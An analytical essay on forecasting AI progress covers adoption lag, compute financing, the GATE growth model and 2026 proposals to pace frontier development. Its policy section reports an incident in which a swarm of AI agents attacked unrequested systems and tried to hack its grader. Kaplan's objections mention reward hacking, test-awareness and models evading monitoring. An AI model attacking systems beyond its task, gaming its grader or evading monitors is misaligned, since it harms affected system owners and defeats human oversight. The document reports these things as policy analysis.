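Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Caution is reasonable, because a tool can pass its tests and still fail in practice. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

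Even where safety matters less, people need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

The most important part of the argument for forecasts of capability is that some knowledge can't be gained in a laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems by collecting data and retraining, but they needed more than two decades because they could safely expand each round of testing only a little. Testing a new drug or economic policy means experimenting on people, and much of what companies know isn't written down.

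Suppose each new version of a product takes six months of laboratory work and 18 months of field trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the cycle shortens from 24 months to 18.6, so progress is only about 1.3 times as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned whether the central ideas in AI research were changing as quickly as the number of papers, which was doubling in less than two years. Researchers had neglected neural networks for decades and had then relied on the transformer for most of the past ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They expected AI to take over research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

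The argument is weakest here, because a field can progress quickly without replacing its central ideas. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made training far faster while relying mostly on existing ideas.

### Has adoption been slow?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Doctors didn't wait for hospitals to approve an AI system, and in one study 76% said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

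Generative AI also spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of Americans had adopted three years after it reached the mass market. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a PC cost far more and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, also objects to the comparison, arguing that search engines, social media and smartphones are more similar to AI and that they took off within years. It adds that surveys of adults leave out businesses that build AI into their own software.

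In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They complained that people confuse deployment, which makes a system available, with diffusion, which changes how people work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with the 76% figure, which shows how much such numbers depend on the question asked.

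There is better evidence for software developers, because coding agents often mark the work they produce. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched about 129,000 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and estimated that 16–23% had adopted coding agents. These tools only became a recognisable category in the first half of 2025. Adoption has therefore been very fast in at least one occupation, though AI is more advanced in software development than in any other.

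### What AI companies can do without outside users

The AI Futures Project's more important reply is that an AI company can adopt its own systems. It has skilled staff, faces little regulation and doesn't have to persuade other institutions, such as hospitals, to use them. If the software feedback loop runs mainly inside such companies, it might not slow much even if other organisations took decades to reorganise.

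The AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson of self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, sometimes after only ten or twenty hours of practice, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need decades of data. But however quickly a car learned to drive, the company would still have to prove it safe. Showing with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without one. This limit on products whose rare failures kill people hardly applies to a training method that a company can test on its own chips.

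In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should count as evidence for or against their view. Their one claim about capability is that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome bottlenecks outside the AI system. They also thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement, and acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

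The AI-driven acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 makes "nowhere near" hard to defend, but it doesn't show that businesses will reorganise any faster.

### How sales limit the growth of compute

Developers pay for compute with revenue and with money from investors, who expect revenue later. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that developers would soon need sums comparable to a sizable share of a large country's economic output. He doubted that anyone would provide that much without seeing AI succeed in the real economy.

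Anthropic's accounts show how soon this could matter. In the third quarter of 2026, it was earning revenue at a rate of roughly $68 billion a year and spending $40 billion a year on compute. The table assumes that its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year and shows three possible rates of revenue growth.

| Yearly revenue growth | Annual revenue after two years | Annual compute spending after two years | Compute spending passes revenue after |
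|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $272 billion | $640 billion | 9 months |
| 3-fold | $612 billion | $640 billion | 22 months |
| 4-fold | $1,088 billion | $640 billion | Never |

If revenue doubled each year, investors or lenders would have to cover a gap of $368 billion a year, not counting staff pay. If they refused, compute spending could eventually grow only as fast as revenue. With calculation per dollar improving 1.5-fold a year, compute would then grow threefold a year instead of sixfold. That gives an s of 0.61 in the earlier delay formula, so a milestone due two years after the limit took effect would arrive about 15 months late. The delay would be shorter if algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as experiments.

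So far, revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Weak sales therefore did not limit compute in 2026, but they could later, because developers must pay for the compute they have ordered even if sales growth slows.

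### More code, but few extra releases

Customers will keep increasing their spending only if AI gives them something worth paying for. The best evidence on whether it does comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. To avoid comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI privately, the study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. It then compared how their output changed.

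| Stage of software development | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Part of that gap arises because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate how these agents affect releases, because the agents can't release software directly. Without the agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

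Demirer and colleagues blame the work people still do after code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage. With equal weights in the CES formula used earlier for research, that elasticity would limit the gain to a factor of 1.26, even if AI supplied unlimited code.

The study also covered four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

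A modest gain in output can support a lot of revenue. If a developer costs $200,000 a year and a 30% rise in releases means 30% more value, an employer could spend up to $60,000 a year on the tools and break even. But if people remain the bottleneck, paying for ten times as much generated code will add little, and spending per developer should level off. Demirer expects companies to ease the bottleneck by using smaller teams and moving people to the later stages.

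### How GATE connects automation to investment

Forecasters can also model the whole economy. Epoch AI's GATE model, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, connects compute, automation and output in a loop. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, starts with the stock of computing hardware, Q:

yearly change in Q = H × I − δ × Q

I is investment in new hardware after allowing for the extra cost of expanding quickly, H is the computing power each dollar buys, and δ is the share of hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, about 30%. Effective compute is Q multiplied by software efficiency. Hardware and software efficiency both improve according to a version of the ideas-production equation with research spending as the input.

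Some effective compute goes into training. The larger the biggest training run, X, the larger the share of work tasks that AI can do, f:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log X − log X₀) / (log X₁ − log X₀)

AI can already do a share f₀ of tasks. It starts taking on more when training compute reaches X₀ and can do all of them at X₁. If X₁ is 10,000 times X₀, each tenfold increase in training compute between the two lets AI do another quarter of the tasks that only people could do at first. Using more compute when the model runs can extend this range somewhat.

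The remaining compute runs "digital workers". If people and digital workers spread their effort evenly within each group of tasks, the economy's effective labour is

W = [f × a^ρ + (1 − f) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the amount of work done on each automated task and h is the amount on each of the others. GATE keeps ρ below zero, so tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Output is then

Y = constant × W^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

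K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, F is anything in fixed supply such as land, and α and μ set how much each contributes. Consumption plus all investment can't exceed output, Y. An imaginary planner divides Y between them to make people as well off as possible over time. Growth from automation raises Y, which can pay for more compute.

The next table shows the most that effective labour could rise if digital workers were unlimited. The default ρ is −0.65, and the last column uses −3, which corresponds to the elasticity Demirer and colleagues found in software.

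| Share of tasks AI can do | Default, displaced workers change tasks | Default, displaced workers stop working | ρ = −3, displaced workers change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 60% | 10-fold | 4.1-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 90% | 345-fold | 35-fold | 22-fold |

Large gains therefore arrive well before full automation. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. A software team's bottlenecks may be a poor guide to those of the whole economy, but the last column shows how much the results depend on the choice.

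### Why GATE is a poor guide to the next few years

In the default simulation, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Immediate investment in AI would be $25 trillion in the model, or about 24% of world output, whereas the largest data center operators' capital spending in 2026 was less than 1% of world output.

Epoch AI offers optional settings that make its model's forecasts more conservative. One assumes that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, another that investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and a third that displaced workers cannot change tasks. In one test, investors gave a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Combined with the setting for research benefits, this cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three settings on, economic growth still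 reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

These settings leave out slow adoption itself, because GATE assumes that AI is put to work on a task as soon as it can do it profitably. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a plain-language introduction to the model, adds that it lets software replace people in physical jobs without robots. The model also omits data shortages and competition between companies. Other omissions make its forecasts too cautious, since it leaves out technological progress outside AI and the kind of software feedback loop that Davidson and Houlden describe.

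GATE's biggest problem for this step of a forecast is its budget. Its simulated planner can spend the whole world's output on chips years before AI earns anything, because the expected later returns are large. Weak sales therefore don't restrict investment as they would for a real company. GATE is useful for exploring how much spending automation could eventually fund, and Epoch AI, its developer, recommends reading the results qualitatively. Simply comparing revenue with compute spending is a better way to find out whether a developer can afford its 2028 training run.

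### Whether faster progress creates its own resistance

Leicht argues that AI progress may limit its own speed, because faster progress creates more friction. A company that grows enormously in two years has to hire, reorganise and support new customers, which could damage the research culture that made it successful. Leicht considers this the weakest of three effects.

Adoption can also slow research by competing with it for chips. If agents can work for twice as long and people use them twice as often, running them takes four times the compute. Developers can't get new capacity quickly, so they have to take chips away from research. Epoch AI's finding that token use was growing much faster than capacity makes this plausible. If a developer's total compute grows 2.5-fold in a year but the share used for training and experiments falls from two-thirds to half, the compute for that work grows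 only 1.9-fold. But the extra customers also help pay for the next round of chips, so part of the loss is temporary.

The third effect is public backlash. Leicht compares the sudden mechanisation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with the slower mechanisation of farming, which gave people time to move and find other work. Faster AI progress would leave institutions less time to adapt and give politicians more reason to intervene.

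Friction of this kind probably exists, but Leicht doesn't measure it, and it would have to grow faster than the benefits of better AI to hold back progress. Progress sped up in 2026, so friction hadn't outgrown those benefits by November. Leicht advises against adding a fixed number of years to a forecast and acknowledges that the argument is less persuasive to anyone who expects a software-driven intelligence explosion. A forecaster can represent the idea by giving research a smaller share of compute in the fast scenarios than in the slow ones.

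### Which forecasts need this step

Forecasts of GDP, wages or employment always need an adoption delay. According to a later essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* page, companies must first build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. The delay should differ by industry, because a software company can adopt a coding agent in weeks while a hospital may need years to approve a diagnostic system.

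Forecasts of what the best model can do within about two years can mostly ignore slow adoption and limited investment, because data centers have long lead times and developers have already ordered much of the compute they will use. Over longer periods, revenue matters a great deal. Forecasters should model sales directly instead of assuming that they follow the slow reorganisation of the economy, because customers may pay for AI long before they learn to use it well.

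A software feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips needs even less from outside users. The exception is when a company gives most of its chips to automated researchers and loses the income from serving customers. It would then need enough cash, or patient enough investors, to last until the research paid off.

For medicines, robots and other products that have to work in the physical world, the capability forecast itself should include time for field trials, because developers may have a promising design years before they know whether it works.

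## How to estimate the effect of a speed limit imposed on purpose

Forecasters can treat a deliberate limit like any other once they know which input it restricts, when it starts to constrain developers, and what they may still do in the meantime. The last is the easiest to overlook. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in late 2026 all let research continue, so developers would lose much less progress than the length of a wait suggests.

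### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down AI progress. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

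The essay set out a three-step plan. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei calls this approach "pacing", which does not mean halting training. The plan was intended to gain an extra year or two for safety research before AI reaches critical levels of ability.

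OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written something similar a few days earlier. He thought no company could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

The November proposals were more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous training or deployment. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other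 measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

| Limit | Status | What it restricts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Research with older models; other uses of the new one |
| 60–90-day wait | Proposed for US law | The same | The same |
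| Delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic's next pretraining run, moved from November to January | The start of one run | All other research |
| Common limits on pretraining loss | Proposed, without a number | Base models that predict text better than the limit allows | Post-training; research on algorithms |

The power to block models is missing from the table because nobody can estimate its effect in advance. The effect depends on how often officials would use the power.

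### What a waiting period costs

Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, and each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. Now add a 60-day wait. Research doesn't stop, because the staff still have the previous model. In those 60 days they do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model. The next model therefore arrives after 100 days instead of 90, and the developer has lost 10 days. The numbers are an illustration, but the rule is general as long as the wait is shorter than the time between models:

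delay per model = length of wait × (1 − 1/u)

Here u is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the previous one. The developer loses only the extra speed the new model would have given it.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the previous one | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8 days |
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
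| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| All research stops during the wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The philosopher-mathematician's shortcut is to use the bottom row.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a mathematician who writes about AI risk, estimated the longest delay that Anthropic's 14-day wait could cause. He assumed that there would be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and that progress would halt completely during each wait. The total delay would then be 84 days, which he thought hopelessly inadequate. If research instead continues during each wait, and each new model would have made it 20% faster, the total delay is only 14 days.

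Simulations give larger numbers than that, because AI speeds up research more and more as takeoff proceeds. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay to two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence. These estimates add up the delays for every model on the way.

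| Wait | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The columns are consistent, but both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Lifland's estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

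These delays are all much shorter than Amodei's year or two. If the delay in Gould and Bostock's result grew in proportion to the wait, developers would have to wait about six months with each model to delay superintelligence by one year. The wait would probably have to be longer, because in their results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

A rule's wording matters as much as the length of the wait it imposes. Amodei's version covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that improved its model in small steps might never trigger it. In a simulation, Lifland generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. A California bill, SB 27, would count the wait from the last time a developer changed the model's weights (its internal numbers). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have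 advised one of the bill's sponsors, report in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would take effect in April 2027. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A median also doesn't show how much a wait would matter in a very fast takeoff, when it would matter most. If AI systems began producing a new generation every three weeks, researchers under a 60-day wait would be using a model about three generations old, and u would be the combined speed-up from all the generations they couldn't use. Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" is fair in that case.

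### Why six weeks without pretraining costs only days

Anthropic's delayed training run looks like the bigger sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's modelling puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

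A six-week delay may be enough for a rival to take the lead, but it can still set Anthropic's research back by much less than six weeks, because its researchers keep working during that time. If the missing model would have made them 20% faster, they lose seven days of progress. They get some of that back because the run that starts in January benefits from six more weeks of improvements to methods.

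A commenter on the announcement asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation and been about to move its chips to post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the announcement, although embedded evaluators could. If a rival overtakes Anthropic in the meantime, the pause may not change when the world's best model reaches a milestone.

### How much a cap on pretraining loss would slow progress

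A cap has no effect until a developer reaches it. Pachocki didn't give a number for the first limit, but expected new transformative abilities once OpenAI's log-perplexity fell to about 0.68–0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the rate of improvement since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower rate of earlier years, it would take about a year and a half to reach even 0.70. A forecaster modelling this proposal should therefore first decide which trend to trust.

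Developers would also need a common unit for loss. When a model splits text into more tokens per word, each prediction is easier. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.6 per token and uses 1.5 tokens per word, while another has a loss of 0.8 per token and uses one token per word. The first has a lower loss per token but a higher loss per word, at 0.9 compared with 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard.

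Once a cap binds, forecasters need to know how fast AI improves without better pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov measured this on 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula that predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's token-adjusted loss. The release-date part of the formula shows how much models improve when loss stays the same.

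Models at a fixed loss improved by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Measuring loss on code, web text or other material made little difference.

The ratio can serve as s in the earlier delay formula. A milestone due one year after the cap starts to bind would then arrive about 11 months late. At the ends of Ivanov's interval, the delay would be 4 or 22 months. Ivanov describes the halving as the most a cap could achieve, because developers who can't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

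Ivanov acknowledges that it is far from clear whether the figure applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT. Some evidence suggests that a cap would slow them less. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic released three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose from 130 to 140.5. That is about 16 points a year on the ECI, if the two scales are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have slowed OpenAI over that period.

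But developers were then adding reasoning to their models for the first time, and they can't do that twice. Pretraining has also improved much faster in 2026, so a cap now would take away more progress than it would have in 2024. And open-weight developers may owe some of their gains at fixed loss to training on the output of closed models, and those models would improve more slowly under a cap. Fifty-two per cent is a reasonable central value, but the uncertainty is wider than Ivanov's interval.

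A cap on the size of training runs might slow developers even less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. California and New York use that figure as the threshold for their frontier AI laws. A hard cap at the same level would have allowed most of those models.

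### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the publication of OpenAI's loss figures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A cap on pretraining loss doesn't account for what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a cap between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

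Developers could also make their loss look worse on purpose. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would spot that trick, but a developer could instead change how it ends a training run, or train partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. Kaplan argues that the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To get a worse score for its finished model, however, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

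Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that loss can be gamed, but they think auditors could catch the worst cases by reading the training code and data. They admit that what counts as gaming may be unclear when a company has honest reasons to change its methods.

Kaplan's most interesting objection is that a cap might make AI less safe. Developers would have a reason to take a smaller base model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic compared four recent models in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing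 that it was being tested. Better pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another problem that Anthropic raised: developers can find better ways to train while a limit holds.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measurements cover more of what matters, though the speedup is very hard to measure, as the dispute over researchers' productivity shows.

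### What happens when a limit ends

Suppose a cap on pretraining holds for a year. Research continues and triples algorithmic efficiency, while the developer's training compute grows fourfold. When the cap ends, the developer can start a run with 12 times the effective compute of its last one, and the resulting model gains abilities that would otherwise have appeared over several models.

The lasting delay is therefore much shorter than the cap. If researchers work at 80% of the speed they would have reached with better models, they do 9.6 months of research during a 12-month cap. After the catch-up run, the developer is only about 2.4 months behind where it would have been. Milestones due well after the cap ends are delayed by little more than that, but those due during the cap are delayed much more. These figures, like those in the earlier example, are illustrative.

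Larsen and colleagues call such a build-up an overhang and note that nearly every kind of limit creates one:

| Limit | What builds up | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on pretraining loss | Unused algorithms, and chips if the developer keeps buying them | One very large jump |
| Waiting period | A finished model that researchers can't use | A small jump in research speed after each wait |
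| Cap on compute for research | Chips doing other work | Developers move the chips back and research speeds up |

Unused algorithms are the most worrying of these because a rival could steal them and make the same jump without having accepted the limit.

Larsen and colleagues still support a cap on loss. A later burst of progress makes a limit harmful only if the damage from the burst outweighs the value of the time gained, and governments might lift the limit gradually or not at all. They would prefer rules that also slow the research. SB 27 includes one such rule, which limits the share of a large developer's compute that may go to frontier research, including training runs and AI agents.

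The square-root rule from *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a rough estimate of such a cap's effect. If a developer had to halve its research compute, research would run at 71% of its former speed, and a milestone due in two years would arrive about ten months late. This delay is much longer than any of the proposed waits would cause, and fewer unused ideas would accumulate during it.

### Pausing, pacing or carrying on

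Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose the benefits, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. In Amodei's view, slowing down in 2023 would have taught researchers little, because the models of the time couldn't act as agents or seriously deceive anyone. Current models can, so researchers could learn far more from a year of studying them.

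The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research, and that the US lead over China is much too short for that. If Amodei is right that US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead, a one- or two-year American slowdown would use up the entire lead unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back.

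Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. *AI 2040*, the project's scenario, calls one such agreement Plan A. If China refused, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China. In a forecast, Plan A could delay the later milestones by years, but Plan B could delay them by no more than the US lead plus any time gained by slowing China.

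Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, even if nobody else does. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the standard reply, that if Anthropic has an 80% chance of developing AI safely and its rivals have 60%, Anthropic makes things worse by dropping out. This reply depends on two numbers that nobody can measure, and every company in the race has an incentive to believe its own is higher.

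Others oppose any general slowdown. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, wrote in an online comment that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits, break promises and let unused compute build up until the pause ended. Sanders also thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering people was tiny, but would support a ban on dangerous superintelligence. The argument about lost benefits is strong for anyone who, like Amodei, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument about unused compute applies more to a pause that ends abruptly than to a slowdown that governments relax in stages.

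Some critics distrust Anthropic as the source of these proposals. When it called for a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the call as a business strategy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the leading company design the rules. Karpf also notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. By December, the proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

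A model of compute and algorithms can't predict whether a government will adopt any of these limits, because that is a political question. It is better to run the forecast once with the limit and once without, and to state the chance of adoption separately, than to blend them into one date. The AI Futures Project's published dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster can add these delays to them without double counting.

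## How to check a slowdown forecast against the record

Researchers and policy analysts have forecast AI slowdowns before. In two well-known cases, they identified a real constraint but were wrong about what would follow.

### Two earlier slowdown forecasts

In 2022, CSET, a technology and security think tank at Georgetown University, forecast that growth in training compute would soon slow and might be slowing already. Training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large runs caused data congestion between processors. CSET thought developers almost certainly couldn't manage all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's growth.

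So far, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown almost as fast since 2020 as it did before. By CSET's figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular, which is 5.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates about fivefold growth a year for the largest training runs since 2020. CSET had the right list of constraints, since Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 examined much the same ones. But CSET underestimated how much more investors would pay.

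In late 2024 many people claimed that pretraining had stalled, because bigger base models no longer seemed much better. OpenAI's loss record, published two years later, partly supports this. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. But Anthropic's loss kept falling during those years, so the stall at OpenAI was not a limit of pretraining itself.

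*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) argues that pretraining had merely become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. A flat line over time could mean that extra compute had stopped helping or that OpenAI had stopped adding it, and the redrawn graph would help distinguish the two.

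Anyone who inferred from the stall that AI systems would improve more slowly was badly wrong. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in March 2023, and the best model 13 months later, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.3. A year after that, OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. An observer in April 2024, who had only the first two scores, could reasonably have declared that progress was over.

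When Benjamin Todd scored forecasts in October 2026, he found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, except company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he had predicted a top score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

This is good evidence that forecasters had been too cautious, but weaker evidence about who would notice a slowdown. Progress sped up during the period Todd scored, which tends to make the most optimistic group look most accurate.

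A slowdown forecast should get separate scores for compute, algorithms and capabilities. The pretraining sceptics of 2024, for example, would have scored fairly well on OpenAI's base models but terribly on what the finished models could do.

### How to test for a change of pace

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line because it has more parameters to adjust, so it can fit better even when there was no slowdown. A fairer test is to fit both lines to only the earlier data and see which better predicts the later data.

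Suppose a benchmark score rises by 5 points every six months, from 100 to 120, and then jumps to 130 over the next six months. A straight line fitted to all six scores predicts 133 next, while a line that bends at 120 predicts 140. If the next score is 140, the bend was real. But if the jump was a fluke and the next score is back on the old trend, it will be 130 again, and the bent line will miss by 10 points and the straight line by only 3.

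Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, applied this test to four measures of ability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The procedure was:

1. Fit each candidate curve to the data up to an early cutoff date, with at least four or five data points.
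2. Predict the later scores and measure the error. Epoch AI chose the next six months as its main test before looking at the results.
3. Add the next data point, refit the curves and predict again, until the data run out.
4. Rank the curves by average error.
5. Repeat the ranking with individual data points left out. A curve counts as one of the best if it beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these repeats.

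Epoch AI tried eight curves, where y is the score and t is time:

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Steady progress throughout |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Reasoning models brought a jump, a new pace or both |
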